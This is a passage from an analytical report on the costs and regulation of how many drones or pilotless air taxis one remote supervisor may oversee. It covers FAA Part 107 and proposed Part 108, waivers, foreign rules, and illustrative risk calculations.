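A cost of $100 an hour is probably somewhat high for drone delivery. Amazon advertised a flight monitor's job in Tolleson, Arizona, at $63,000 to $139,000 a year, or about $30 to $67 an hour for full-time work. Adding 40 percent for benefits, taxes and office costs gives $42 to $94 an hour. An air taxi supervisor who has to talk to air traffic control may cost more.

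### Breaks, spare people and idle aircraft

Dividing by N assumes that every paid hour is an hour at the screen with a full set of aircraft. A more realistic version is:

supervision cost per aircraft hour = C × (paid hours ÷ screen hours) × (1 + spare staff share) ÷ average aircraft in flight per supervisor

If a supervisor costs $100 an hour, an approved ratio of 1:20 implies a cost of $5 per aircraft hour. The actual cost is higher for a company whose supervisors spend six hours of an eight-hour shift at the screen, which pays one spare person for every four on duty, and whose demand varies so much that each supervisor averages 12 drones in the air. It pays $100 × 1.33 × 1.25 ÷ 12, or about $14 per aircraft hour. A ratio of about 1:7 would cost the same if supervisors worked without breaks or backup.

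A higher ceiling on drones per pilot may save nothing when demand is low. After the FAA proposed its new BVLOS rule in 2025, Wing's *A rule for the future* reported more than 110,000 US deliveries in 90 days, or about 1,200 a day. If each flight took 20 minutes and the service ran 14 hours a day, Wing had an average of about 29 drones in the air nationwide. One pilot at 1:50 could have covered that average, so raising the ceiling to 1:100 would have saved nothing except perhaps during lunch and dinner peaks.

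Companies spread their flights over several cities, and how they assign those cities to supervisors can affect staffing more than the limit on drones per supervisor. Zipline's *Introducing the future of remote operations for commercial drones* describes a plan to give every major metropolitan area its own controller. A company that did this in 13 areas would need 13 people on duty even if each area had only two drones flying. Wing's remote centres work across time zones, so a pilot can handle flights in Virginia or Texas. This helps keep pilots busy when one area is quiet, but they also have to follow the weather in more places.

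Centralising the work saves money even at a low ratio. A Zipline manager said the company could not station operators at hundreds or thousands of small launch sites. At a site with three 20-minute flights a day, the company would pay someone for a whole shift to oversee one hour of flying. From a remote centre, the same person could oversee flights from several sites, one at a time.

Cargo operators could also save on pilots this way. A pilot who flies a small freighter out in the morning and back in the evening might spend two hours flying and the rest of the day waiting. If flights from different places were staggered, a remote pilot could fly four such aircraft in turn during an eight-hour shift. This would cut the pilot cost per flight by three quarters while keeping the ratio at 1:1. It would work less well for a freight network in which every aircraft has to leave at dawn.

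A higher ratio may also require better automation, which adds to the cost of every flight. Suppose a more capable traffic sensor and a second radio link add $4,000 to the cost of a drone that flies 2,000 hours in its life, or $2 per flight hour. Going from three drones per supervisor to six saves $17 per flight hour, so the equipment is well worth buying. Going from 20 to 50 saves $3, so the company gains $1. Going from 50 to 100 saves only $1, so the company loses money unless the equipment also prevents crashes or failed deliveries.

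### A $5 parcel and a four-seat taxi

On the figures above, a company that earns $5 per delivery cannot pay for supervision at 1:1, 1:3 or even 1:6, since the supervisor alone would cost $5.56 per parcel at 1:6. Supervision would take a third of the price at 1:20 and about 7 percent at 1:100. Ten-minute trips would halve these costs, but at 1:3 the supervisor would still cost more than the delivery earns. The claim that the business depends on the ratio is therefore correct for parcels, at least up to about 20 drones per person.

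A model from the consultancy McKinsey, cited by DroneDJ, similarly puts the cost of a delivery at about $1.50 to $2 if one operator can manage 20 drones. The estimate looks optimistic. If a supervisor costs $100 an hour and each trip takes 20 minutes, supervision alone would cost $1.67 per delivery at 1:20, leaving almost nothing for batteries, maintenance or ground staff. The estimate must be based on cheaper labour, shorter trips or both. At $50 an hour and ten minutes per trip, for example, supervision would cost 42 cents.

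At very large volumes, even the small savings beyond 1:20 add up. *Zipline Seeks FAA Approval For 130,000 Daily Drone Deliveries In Arizona* (Walsh, 2026) describes a plan for the Phoenix and Tucson areas. Zipline currently makes 3,000 deliveries a day worldwide, according to its slides. With 20-minute flights over a 14-hour day, 130,000 deliveries would put about 3,100 drones in the air at once. That would require 155 supervisors on duty at 1:20 and 31 at 1:100. The higher ratio would save about $173,000 a day, or $63 million a year, before any allowance for breaks or spare staff. *Uber's Drone Delivery Bet* (Daleo, 2026) reports that Uber wants one million drone deliveries a day by 2029, which would give it a correspondingly stronger reason to raise the ratio.

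An air taxi brings in much more revenue per flight. If four passengers pay $100 each for a 30-minute trip, the company collects $400. Supervision costs $50 of that at 1:1, $17 at 1:3 and $2.50 at 1:20. Going from one taxi per supervisor to three saves $33 a trip, or 8 percent of the fares, and going from three to 20 saves another $14.

Wisk's programme manager Annie Cheng told Brinkmann that not needing one pilot for each aircraft lowers operating costs. This is true, but part of the gain comes from taking the pilot out of the aircraft. Wisk's aircraft has no cockpit, so all four seats are for passengers. If a pilot took one of them, the company would lose up to $100 in fares per trip in this example and still have to pay the pilot. Moving the pilot to the ground frees that seat even at a 1:1 ratio. So the company could gain more from having no pilot aboard than from having each supervisor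 oversee three taxis.

The ratio matters more when fares are low. At $30 a seat, supervision costs 42 percent of a full taxi's fares at 1:1 and 14 percent at 1:3. Wisk considers the 1:3 ratio essential to making air taxis affordable, and at $30 a seat it has a good case. At $100 a seat, the company could start at 1:1 and raise the ratio later.

### When other costs matter more

Whether a company should work on the ratio or on something else depends on the flight's other costs. The next table adds assumed figures for these, $20 per flight hour for a drone and $600 for an air taxi, only to show the difference in scale.

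| Aircraft per supervisor | Drone, total per flight hour | Air taxi, total per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $120 | $700 |
| 3 | $53 | $633 |
| 6 | $37 | $617 |
| 20 | $25 | $605 |

Going from 1:1 to 1:3 cuts the drone's total cost by 56 percent and the taxi's by just under 10 percent. Supervision makes up less than half the total cost once N exceeds C divided by the other costs per hour. For this drone, that takes more than five aircraft per supervisor. Supervision is already less than half the taxi's cost at 1:1, which is a reason to doubt that an air taxi company would fail just because it couldn't reach a high ratio.

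How many hours each taxi flies could easily matter more. Suppose $400 of the taxi's $600 covers fixed costs such as the aircraft, its landing sites and certification. If the $400 is based on eight flight hours a day and the taxi flies only six, it rises to $533. The extra $133 is twice what the company saves by going from 1:1 to 1:3. Too few landing pads, slow charging or a week of bad weather could each reduce flying time that much.

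Seeking certification for a high ratio can also delay revenue. A fleet of 50 air taxis, each flying 2,000 hours a year, would save about $6.7 million a year at 1:3 compared with 1:1. If proving that 1:3 is safe delayed the first passenger flight by a year, the company would give up a year of fares for that saving. Wing raised its ratio ceiling in Australia after five years of deliveries there, and an air taxi company could similarly collect evidence at a low ratio while earning money.

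*Uber wants a million autonomous drone deliveries a day* (Popular AI newsletter, 2026) argues that Uber's target depends less on the aircraft than on finding usable drop-off spots at homes, flying in poor weather, limiting noise and having a fallback when a drone cannot deliver. The fallback alone can cost more than doubling the number of drones per supervisor saves. If 5 percent of orders go to a courier at $10 each, the average order costs 50 cents more, while going from 50 drones per supervisor to 100 saves 33 cents.

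Demand can also limit growth before supervision does. The FAA's environmental documents for six Amazon sites in Florida project that each will gradually reach up to 1,000 flights a day. With 20-minute flights over 14 hours, a site at full volume would have about 24 drones in the air. Until orders approach that level, a supervisor assigned to one site at a 1:20 ratio would have fewer than 20 drones to oversee, and the company would gain more from new customers than from a higher limit on drones per supervisor.

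By these figures, an air taxi company that planned for 1:6 but was limited to 1:3 would pay about $2 more per seat. A parcel company limited to 1:10 instead of 1:20 would pay $1.67 more per delivery, a third of the $5 delivery price. Parcel companies therefore have a stronger financial reason to resist a low limit.

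## How regulators set limits

Aviation regulators usually set the highest ratio of aircraft to supervisors that a company may use, and they have three ways of doing so. They can set one legal limit for everyone. They can examine each company's aircraft, staff and routes, and write a ratio into that company's approval. Or they can set no number in law and require the company or the manufacturer to stay within a ratio it can show to be safe. The United States combines a legal limit of one drone per person with case-by-case exceptions. In August 2025, the FAA proposed that manufacturers state a ratio for each aircraft.

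An inspector can check a legal maximum just by counting, but the same number may be too strict for one job and too loose for another. A limit of ten drones per person would be far below the 76 or so that Wing's pilots oversaw with little strain in a simulator. It would also allow ASSURE's simulated firefighting supervisor, who often had too much to do with four drones, to take on six more.

An individual approval can take such differences into account, but the regulator has to repeat the work for every applicant, and each decision applies only to the operation assessed.

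If the law requires a company to show that its ratio of aircraft to supervisors is safe, the ratio can rise as automation improves without a new law. But unless the law also sets how strong the evidence must be, the reviewer decides. Suppose a regulator wants to be 95 percent confident that supervisors respond too late to fewer than one urgent alert in 1,000. If the alerts are independent, the company must test about 3,000 of them without a single late response. At 20 alerts an hour, that takes 150 hours in a simulator for each fleet size and software version. If the regulator accepts one late response in 100, 15 hours are enough.

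### One drone per person, with exceptions

Section 107.35 of Part 107, the US rule for small commercial drones since 2016, bars anyone from acting as remote pilot in command or visual observer for more than one drone at a time.

The limit of one drone per pilot fits the way Part 107 keeps drones away from other aircraft. According to the FAA's *Drone Integration Concept of Operations* (2025), the rule kept the traditional principle that every pilot must see and avoid other traffic, so it requires pilots to keep their drone in sight. Someone watching one drone cannot reliably watch the sky around another. This reason is much weaker when software detects traffic and the drone is out of sight, but the limit still applies unless the FAA waives it.

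To get a waiver, an applicant must convince the FAA that the flights will be safe under stated conditions. Ljungren's team needed two waivers for its tests with security drones, one for flying beyond visual line of sight and one for assigning several drones to one operator. The project also specified how the drones should behave when something went wrong, what the operator's displays and alerts should provide, which procedures and training the crew needed, and how to check whether a location was suitable. The 1:6 ratio depended on all of these, so another company could not simply copy it into its own application.

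Delivery companies that carry other people's goods for pay beyond visual line of sight have mostly worked under Part 135, the rules for air carriers. Those rules were written for aircraft with a pilot on board, so the FAA usually has to exempt the companies from some of them, and from some of the general operating rules in Part 91 and the pilot certification rules in Part 61. The FAA sets the limit on drones per pilot in the conditions of an exemption or waiver, so one company can have several limits, as Zipline does.

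The FAA considers this system unsustainable. It has issued thousands of waivers under Part 107 alone, and Pilot Institute cites a pipeline company that has to track 20 separate waivers for its inspections. The agency says the conditions in its approvals have become more uniform over time, which usually leads it to write a general rule. The ratio has not become more uniform, though conditions such as equipment and procedures may have. Recent US approvals and plans for delivery drones range from 1:1 to 1:100, so the FAA had no common number to turn into law.

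### Part 108 and the manufacturer's ratio

Congress told the FAA in 2024 to propose a rule for routine BVLOS flights within four months. The agency published its proposal, Part 108, on 7 August 2025, about 11 months late. It then had 16 months, until 7 December 2026, to issue the final rule. Ryan reported on 3 December that the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs had been reviewing the final text since 10 July. The final rule may therefore differ from the proposal.

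Part 108 would cover drones of up to 1,320 pounds, mostly below 400 feet, and DLA Piper (2025) points out that it would not allow them to carry people. It would therefore not settle the ratio for air taxis or for large cargo planes that fly at ordinary altitudes among crewed aircraft.

A flight coordinator would watch the drones, with much less control than a pilot has. Coordinators could use buttons, knobs or touchscreens for simple commands, such as a change of speed, altitude or heading, according to an FAA explanation quoted in DroneXL (2025). The proposal rules out designs that rely on a stick, pedals or a throttle.

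This restriction should make high ratios easier to reach, because a coordinator who can only send short commands cannot spend ten minutes flying one drone by hand. It also removes manual control as a last resort for faults that no simple command can fix. Some of the existing evidence becomes harder to apply, such as Ljungren's limit of six drones, which came from a system in which the operator had to be ready to take control at any time.

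Pilot Institute explains that section 108.720 of the proposal would require the manufacturer's operating instructions to state the ratio of aircraft to flight coordinators. A coordinator could oversee several drones only if those instructions allowed it. The proposal does not set a general number of drones per coordinator.

An industry standards body would write a technical standard for these drones, and the FAA would decide whether to accept it as a way of meeting the rule. The manufacturer would test its drone against the standard and declare that it complied. The FAA would not issue a traditional airworthiness certificate. According to an FAA fact sheet, the manufacturer would also develop the drone's operating limitations. The company flying the drone would have to follow them.

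A manufacturer that sets the ratio knows the automation well but may not know where customers will use it. Suppose it states a ratio of 1:20, or one coordinator for 20 drones. One customer delivers medicine along a quiet rural route, and another flies near a hospital heliport and has to keep calling its launch staff. Traffic and communication can add more work than extra drones do, so the heliport company's coordinators might struggle with 20 drones, while the rural company's could oversee that many easily.

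The FAA could correct for this when it reviews the customer's application. FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* reports that the agency would evaluate each request to fly multiple drones individually. The manufacturer's ratio would then be the maximum, and the FAA could approve a lower one for a difficult location. But experts interviewed for Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* found the proposed rule inconsistent about when one supervisor may oversee a whole fleet, so companies may disagree about how the manufacturer's ratio and the FAA's review work together.

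Manufacturers also have a reason to state a high ratio of drones to coordinators, since it makes their drones cheaper to operate. The incentive is stronger at companies such as Wing and Zipline, which fly drones they design themselves. Liability gives companies a reason not to set the ratio too high. The FAA plans to hold the company, rather than an individual pilot, liable for unsafe outcomes, so a company that gave a coordinator too many drones could not escape the consequences by blaming the coordinator.

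Under Part 108, the FAA would require flight coordinators only "if necessitated by the aircraft design". DroneXL concludes that nobody would have to monitor a drone's flights if the manufacturer showed, and the FAA accepted, that it did not need a coordinator. The company operating the drone would still need an operations supervisor, but that person does not watch individual drones. Whether a drone needs a coordinator at all could therefore be the most important decision about supervision, and removing the coordinator should require stronger evidence than raising the ratio from 1:20 to 1:30.

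### A fleet of 100 is not a ratio of 1:100

Part 108 does contain limits on the number of aircraft, but they apply to a company's fleet. A company could apply for a permit, which involves a simpler review, or for an operating certificate, which involves closer oversight. Pilot Institute lists these caps for permits:

| Type of permit | Most aircraft in the fleet | Heaviest aircraft |
|---|---|---|
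| Package delivery | 100 | 55 pounds |
| Demonstration | 50 | 110 pounds |
| Aerial survey | 25 | 110 pounds |
| Civic interest, such as disaster response | 25 | 110 pounds |
| Agriculture | 10 | 1,320 pounds |
| Training | 10 | 1,320 pounds |
| Recreation | 1 | 55 pounds |

Suppose a delivery company has a permit and 100 drones, each in the air a third of the time, so about 33 are flying at any moment. Under the same fleet cap, the company needs four coordinators on duty if the manufacturer's instructions allow each to oversee 10 drones, but only one if they allow 50.

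The caps limit how much flying a company can do after the simpler review. They are a poor guide to how many aircraft one person can supervise, although a small cap can make a high ratio irrelevant. For example, a farm company with ten drones gains nothing from instructions that allow one person to supervise 20.

Certificates often have no fleet cap, but in return the company has to run a training programme and a safety management system, a formal process for finding and reducing risks. A certificate holder with 600 drones might have 200 in the air, and would need 20 coordinators at a ratio of one coordinator to 10 drones. Its ratio would be no higher than a permit holder's if both flew the same drones under the same instructions.

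The number 100 can be confusing because it also appears in Zipline's list of approvals, where it is a ratio, and in ASSURE's simulation of delivery drones, where ASSURE chose it as an input. Neither figure is evidence that a permit holder could put one person in charge of its whole fleet.

### Five hours of experience

The proposal is more specific about the coordinator's experience and working hours than about the number of drones. A coordinator would need five hours of supervised operating experience on the same make and model within the past 12 months. Coordinators could be on duty for up to 14 hours a day and 50 hours a week, with ten hours of rest before each day's work and one day off a week.

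The five-hour requirement could give trainees very different amounts of practice. If each drone needs help once every ten flight hours on average, a trainee overseeing one drone for five hours has about a 39 percent chance of seeing at least one problem, while a trainee overseeing 20 would see about ten. According to Pilot Institute's summary, the requirement depends on the drone's make and model, not the size of the fleet, so a person could apparently qualify with one drone and then start overseeing 20.

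Coordinators would not need an FAA certificate or medical examination. The FAA reasons that the drones and their control systems vary too much for one standard exam. Pilot Institute objected in its comments, as DroneXL (2025) reported, pointing out that airline dispatchers, who plan and follow flights from the ground, need a certificate and 200 hours of training at an approved facility.

The comparison with airline dispatchers is imperfect because dispatchers handle passenger airliners. The FAA is probably right that a single exam would suit few drone systems, but each company could still test whether its coordinators notice a low battery among 20 drones or remember a drone they had to leave for a minute. Earlier experiments found such lapses far more often than an inability to give the right command, and five hours of routine flying or a written exam might not reveal them.

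### What pilots, companies and researchers wanted

The FAA's official record of the proposal (2025) lists 1,025,014 comments. DLA Piper (2025) put the total at just over 3,000 when the comment period closed. The larger count presumably includes mass mailings from organised campaigns, so it probably does not represent a million separate arguments.

The Air Line Pilots Association, a union, and the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) are mainly worried that the proposed Part 108 will increase the risk of collisions with crewed aircraft, FLYING reported. Drones currently have to give way to all crewed aircraft. Under Part 108, a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position would have to give way to drones in some areas, though not near airports, in the busiest controlled airspace or over the densest crowds.

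This dispute over right of way also affects the supervision ratio. If fewer crewed aircraft have the right of way, the drone's software has to avoid fewer of them, and coordinators have fewer encounters to follow. In theory, each coordinator could then oversee more drones. But the danger would not fall as much as the workload, because a helicopter pilot may not see a small drone in time to give way.

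The risk is greatest close to structures such as power lines and bridges. The FAA proposes to give drones the right of way within 50 feet of them and not to require detect-and-avoid equipment there, because it expects almost no crewed aircraft. Vertical Aviation International, a helicopter association, disagreed, noting that a small sample of its members flew more than 25,000 hours a year that close to structures. A coordinator with 20 drones could not watch the sky around each one well enough to replace the missing sensors. A high ratio of drones to coordinators would therefore be hard to defend there unless the drones carried sensors anyway or the company knew that no helicopters were around.

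The FAA has not settled the matter. In January 2026 it reopened the comment period and, in *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*, asked for more views on right of way and on electronic devices that make aircraft visible to each other. Ryan notes that a later Government Accountability Office report found gaps in the agency's plans for preventing collisions between crewed and uncrewed aircraft.

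Some in the drone industry objected to removing the pilot. One critic told Commercial UAV News that the proposal leaves no room for a pilot in the loop, and that the almost half a million people with Part 107 certificates could not fly their drones beyond visual line of sight without automation. University of Notre Dame researchers, who have flown swarms under a waiver of the one-drone limit, made a similar argument in Drone Response Lab's *Comments on the Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*, writing that in emergencies, pilots and automation often have to work together and make critical changes in real time.

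Allowing both automatic flight and manual control would make a single ratio per aircraft hard to justify. A rescue pilot might oversee eight drones while they search automatically, but if one needs guiding around a collapsed building, the pilot can hardly watch the other seven. The operating instructions would need a ratio for each mode, or a rule for handing over the remaining drones.

The Notre Dame researchers suggested that the FAA certify test sites and accept their performance tests as evidence, but did not propose a number of aircraft per supervisor. Such sites could run the same simultaneous faults for every manufacturer, so that 1:20 ratios from different companies would be roughly comparable.

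Autonomy Global's *Clear Words, Safer Skies* includes a contributor's request that the FAA define "scalable" operations, a term the proposal often uses without explanation. Under the suggested definition, a company must be able to safely increase the number of drones it controls at once to at least 50. This would clarify the fleet size but not how many drones each person oversees, since 50 coordinators with one drone each could meet the definition as well as one coordinator with 50.

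### From experiments to a rule

Some numbers in Part 108 can be traced to a source. The FAA says that the maximum weight of 1,320 pounds comes from the recommendations of an industry-led advisory committee that it set up in 2021. The committee reported in March 2022 after nine months of work, and the FAA started the Part 108 project based on its advice. The right-of-way changes also came from the committee, and AOPA (2025) complained that the FAA had kept using reasoning that AOPA had opposed at the time.

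No similar link to research is known for the decision to let manufacturers state the ratio. The FAA paid for two relevant studies, ASSURE's simulations and the security-drone tests. Ljungren's tests took place more than a year after the committee reported, so they cannot have influenced its advice. The FAA had both studies by late September 2023, almost two years before it published the proposal. But the proposal does not limit coordinators to six aircraft or any other number, and the FAA credits the committee in its account of the rule's origins.

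Pilot groups noticed a similar gap elsewhere in the proposal and, in a joint statement published by AOPA (2025), asked the FAA to release the data on drone flights and incidents that it had used. Their request was mainly about collisions, but the same data could show how often drones need help from a person. That rate is the main missing input in calculations of fan-out and overlapping faults.

The studies may still affect limits through industry standards. Ljungren's report says its minimum requirements will go to standards organisations as a starting point for rules on multi-drone flight. If a standards body adopts them and the FAA accepts the standard, a manufacturer might have to repeat something like Ljungren's task analysis and simulator trials before stating a ratio of aircraft to supervisors. Each of these steps is uncertain, and ASTM International's 2026 draft guide still assumed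 one pilot in command for each aircraft.

Ljungren's team also contributed its flight-control changes to ArduPilot and MAVLink, two open-source projects that many drone makers use. Manufacturers can adopt this code without any regulator's involvement, which gives them the drone behaviour from the tests but not the staffing, training or six-drone limit that went with it.

NASA's m:N Working Group lets companies, researchers and public agencies compare results before they write standards or applications, but it has no power to set limits.

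The group stopped focusing solely on the ratio, much as the FAA decided not to set a general number. This similarity doesn't show that one influenced the other, because both may have noticed that the answer depends on the automation and the task.

For now, research affects US limits most clearly through individual approvals, in which a company submits its own tests and the FAA decides on a ratio for that company. Pilot Institute notes that under the proposal, companies could no longer apply for Part 107 waivers to fly beyond visual line of sight, so some would have to use Part 108 instead. A company with years of safe flights at 1:20 would want them to count as evidence for the manufacturer's ratio. They should carry some weight, but only if the company also reports how many drones each person actually had in the air and how often several needed help at once. If pilots approved for 1:20 usually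 had six drones in the air, their flights would be weak evidence that 1:20 is safe.

### Limits in other countries

An approval in one country does not automatically apply in another. Under the Chicago Convention, the treaty that created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a pilotless aircraft needs special authorisation from every country it flies over. A cargo company allowed to use one supervisor for three aircraft at home might therefore have to assign a separate supervisor to each aircraft before it crosses a border.

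Most other approvals for one person to fly several drones are also case by case. In the European Union, companies that want to fly beyond the standard limits usually carry out a Specific Operations Risk Assessment, or SORA. They rate the chance of meeting crewed aircraft and the danger to people on the ground, which depends on the drone's size and speed and on how many people live below. Together, the two ratings give a level from I to VI, and higher levels require stronger evidence about the company's equipment, procedures and crew.

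In a Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), regulators consider the ratio of pilots to aircraft mainly through evidence about the crew and the control station. European approvals have typically allowed one pilot to supervise four aircraft, and some have allowed ten. Two pilots supervised 600 drones in one light show, but those drones flew a rehearsed pattern over a closed area. The United Kingdom introduced its own version of SORA in 2025.

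SORA expresses safety targets per flight hour, which suits independent faults better than storms or network failures that affect many aircraft at once. Twenty drones that each crash once in 100,000 hours have the same rate per flight hour whether they crash one at a time or all on the same afternoon. An authority that approves a high ratio of aircraft to supervisors therefore also needs to consider what happens when the whole fleet needs help at the same time.

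Australia normally allows a person to fly only one drone at a time but approves exceptions, such as Wing's ratio of one pilot to 50 drones. The accident at the Melbourne light show, another exception, shows that a ratio is of little use without the conditions attached to it. A limit of 400 drones per pilot would not have prevented the accident, because the wind was too strong for any of the drones. A wind check before take-off could have kept them all on the ground.

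Since 2019, Canada has let one pilot fly up to five drones from a single control station if the manufacturer designed the system for it, and has required special approval for more. New rules for flights beyond visual line of sight followed on 4 November 2025. They relaxed the rules on distance but kept the pilot's qualification, which the FAA proposes to drop, and added new certifications for pilots and operators. Furchtgott-Roth (2025), in a comment on Part 108, cited the Canadian rules as a sign that other countries were moving ahead of the United States.

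New Zealand's highest reported ratio for crop spraying is one supervisor to three aircraft. A US agricultural permit covers ten aircraft, but that is the size of the fleet, and a US farm company might still need a coordinator for each drone. Spraying drones are often heavy and fly low over fields where people may be working, so there is little time to react to a mistake.

| Place and activity | Aircraft per person | How the limit arises |
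|---|---|---|
| United States, Part 107 | 1 | Law, with waivers |
| United States, proposed Part 108 | No general number | Manufacturer's instructions and FAA review |
| Canada, rule from 2019 | Up to 5 | Law and manufacturer's instructions, with special approval for more |
| European Union | Typically 4, sometimes 10 | Individual approval after a risk assessment |
| Australia, Wing deliveries | Up to 50 | Individual approval |
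| New Zealand, crop spraying | Up to 3 | Highest ratio reported |

The New Zealand and Australian drones do different jobs, so the difference between three and 50 does not show that New Zealand is stricter. A fairer comparison would need two regulators' decisions on the same drone, software and type of route. Until such decisions exist, a company can use a foreign approval to show that a ratio is possible, but it still has to show that its own supervisors can manage it.

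## Whether passenger aircraft need stricter limits than cargo drones

Regulators have approved supervision ratios for delivery drones, which carry nobody, whereas Wisk plans to have one supervisor oversee three passenger aircraft. When the route and automation are the same, the people on board are a good reason to allow fewer aircraft per supervisor. But a heavy cargo aircraft over a city can endanger almost as many people as an air taxi, so a limit based only on whether an aircraft carries passengers would be too loose for some cargo flights.

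### The case for a stricter limit

A supervisor of delivery drones can usually accept losing one. If a drone is losing power over a busy street, the supervisor or the software can bring it down in an empty car park, and the company loses a drone and a parcel. Doing the same with an air taxi might kill the passengers, so its supervisor has fewer acceptable options and may need longer to choose between them.

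A crash is also more likely to kill someone when the aircraft is an air taxi carrying passengers, because they are in danger wherever it comes down. A falling delivery drone usually hits no one, because most of the ground under it has nobody on it.

Passengers can also cause emergencies on an aircraft that is working perfectly, for example when one of them has chest pains or panics.

The public may also tolerate fewer accidents when aircraft carry passengers. In late June 2026, a piloted light sport aircraft had a serious accident in China. EHang, a Chinese company that makes the EH216-S, a two-seat pilotless aircraft, was then waiting for permission to sell flights to the public in Hefei. *商业化审批延后，亿航智能撤回全年营收指引* (Wu, 2026) reports that EHang's chief executive told investors the accident had delayed the approval, although the accident had no direct connection with the company's aircraft. EHang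 had just withdrawn its revenue forecast, so it had a reason to blame outside events. But if the account is right, one fatal crash of a pilotless air taxi could ground the whole industry for a long time.

### The case against

The number of aircraft per supervisor is a poor measure of risk. Overseeing three air taxis that can divert and land by themselves may take less work than overseeing one that needs a decision at every step. If the law required one supervisor for each passenger aircraft, a company that built aircraft needing less supervision could not use them to save on staff, and would have less reason to build them.

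A heavy cargo drone that falls on a crowded street can be about as dangerous to the people below as a small passenger aircraft. The proposed Part 108 would allow drones of up to 1,320 pounds, about 3 percent less than the maximum take-off weight of the EH216-S passenger aircraft.

Unlike passengers, people under a cargo route have also not agreed to the risk and don't benefit from the flight. This is a reason to protect people on the ground at least as well as passengers.

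The objection is strongest for cargo flights over cities. A cargo company can often reduce the danger to people on the ground by flying over farmland or a river, but an air taxi's passengers are on board whatever route it takes.

### A budget for late responses

A regulator could start from the rate of fatal accidents it is willing to accept and work out how often a supervisor may respond too late:

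tolerable chance of a late response = permitted fatal accidents per flight hour ÷ (urgent events per flight hour × chance that a late response kills someone)

All the inputs here are illustrative. Suppose the regulator allows one fatal accident from late responses per ten million flight hours, and each aircraft urgently needs a person's help once every 1,000 hours. The table's last column adds a simple model in which each urgent case takes five minutes and a response is late whenever the supervisor is already handling another.

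| Aircraft | Chance that a late response kills someone | Tolerable chance of a late response | Most aircraft per supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel drone over a suburb | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | Over 1,000 |
| Heavy cargo drone over farmland | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 121 |
| Heavy cargo drone over a city | 1 in 4 | 1 in 2,500 | 5 |
| Air taxi with passengers | 1 in 2 | 1 in 5,000 | 3 |

The figures in the first two rows are not realistic ratios, because routine work would fill the supervisor's time long before overlapping emergencies became a problem. The air taxi result matches Wisk's planned ratio only by coincidence. The comparison between rows matters more than the individual figures. Moving the heavy cargo drone from farmland to a city lowers its limit far more than replacing the cargo with passengers does.

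The reliability of the automation matters even more. If the air taxi needed urgent help once every 2,000 hours instead of every 1,000, its limit would rise from three to ten. If it needed help every 500 hours, the limit would fall to one. This is because halving the number of urgent events doubles the tolerable chance of a late response and halves the chance that two events overlap. One supervisor could therefore safely oversee more air taxis with very reliable automation than cargo drones with less reliable automation.

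The answer also depends on whether the regulator counts accidents or deaths. Suppose a fatal air taxi crash kills all four passengers, and a fatal cargo crash in a city kills two people on average. If the regulator permits one death in ten million flight hours instead of one fatal accident, the limit for air taxis falls from three per supervisor to one, and the limit for cargo drones over a city falls from five to three.

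But a lower ratio may not be enough. The model assumes that a supervisor who is free always responds in time, but people miss alerts even when they oversee only one aircraft. If such a supervisor responded late to one urgent event in 1,000, that would be five times the tolerable rate for the air taxi. The company would then have to make the aircraft less dependent on a quick response. China's regulator took this approach in its special conditions for the EH216-S, reproduced in ICAO's *Special Conditions for EHang EH216-S Unmanned Aircraft System* (2022). If one propulsion system fails, the others must keep working without immediate action by the crew, and the aircraft must be able to fly by itself if it loses its data links.

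It would also be hard to prove that a supervisor responds late less than once in 5,000 times. For 95 percent confidence, a company would need about 15,000 independent urgent events with no late responses. By comparison, NASA's experiment with one, three and five simulated Reapers had 265 traffic conflicts in total. The calculation leaves out events such as storms that can affect several aircraft at once.

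### What passengers add to the supervisor's work

Someone on the ground has to be able to talk to the passengers. The Chinese special conditions require a two-way voice link and cameras that show the inside and outside of the cabin. Passengers can start a call, and the equipment has to answer automatically. A nervous passenger could therefore start talking while the supervisor is dealing with a fault on another aircraft.

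Even rare passenger calls could delay too many urgent responses. If each of three air taxis had one two-minute call every five flight hours, the supervisor would be on a call 2 percent of the time. If urgent alerts had to wait until the call ended, 2 percent of responses would be delayed, 100 times the tolerable rate of late responses in the example. Urgent alerts therefore have to be able to interrupt calls, or someone else, such as Wisk's hospitality staff, has to answer the passengers.

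Passengers are also likely to call when the supervisor is busiest. If a storm forces three air taxis to divert, passengers in all three may ask what is happening while the supervisor is looking for places to land. A recorded message to every cabin could answer most of these questions, but it would not help a passenger having a panic attack.

In a medical emergency, the supervisor has to decide where to land. A pad three minutes away may be worse than one eight minutes away beside a hospital, depending on what is wrong with the passenger and how quickly an ambulance can reach each pad. A colleague could talk to the passenger and call the ambulance, but the supervisor would still have to change the route and inform air traffic control. Better flight software may make the diversion easier, but it does not reduce how often passengers fall ill.

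If a fire breaks out with no crew on board, the supervisor may have to explain to untrained passengers how to use the extinguisher while the aircraft heads for a landing site. The special conditions call for an extinguisher that passengers can reach and use, and for exits that open from both inside and outside.

The supervisor's work continues after an emergency landing. The EH216-S has 16 propellers, and passengers should not climb out until these have stopped. The supervisor may have to tell them to wait, or to get out quickly if there is smoke, and then direct rescuers to the aircraft. The supervision ratio counts only aircraft in flight, so someone with two taxis in the air and a third being evacuated on the ground would have a nominal ratio of 1:2, although the third taxi probably needs the most attention.

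Security is also harder without crew. If one passenger threatens another or tries to open a door, the supervisor can speak to them, land the aircraft and call the police, but cannot physically intervene. A passenger might also pretend to be ill to make the aircraft land. The supervisor would probably have to treat the claim as real, because ignoring a real illness could be fatal.

Companies can give much of this work to other staff, but a service with one supervisor and one passenger assistant for three taxis has two people for three aircraft, even if it advertises a ratio of 1:3.

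### How the law treats people and cargo

In the United States, the proposed Part 108 does not cover passenger flights. The European Union sorts drone flights into open, specific and certified categories. The certified category has the strictest requirements and covers all flights that carry people, flights over crowds with drones at least three metres across, and some flights with dangerous goods. Many other cargo flights can stay in the specific category, where companies use the SORA risk assessment, unless the authority decides that the risk requires certification. Approvals in the specific category for one pilot to oversee four or ten drones are therefore not a precedent for passenger flights.

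China also has three classes, but it puts more cargo flights in the strictest one. *民用无人驾驶航空器运行安全管理规则* (2024), the Ministry of Transport's operating rules for civil drones, assigns flights that carry people to that class, along with flights of large drones over densely populated areas. This fits the argument that a heavy drone over a city can be as dangerous as a passenger aircraft. Whatever the aircraft carries, an operator who flies it automatically beyond visual line of sight must be able to override it at any time, which would be difficult if several aircraft needed overriding at once.

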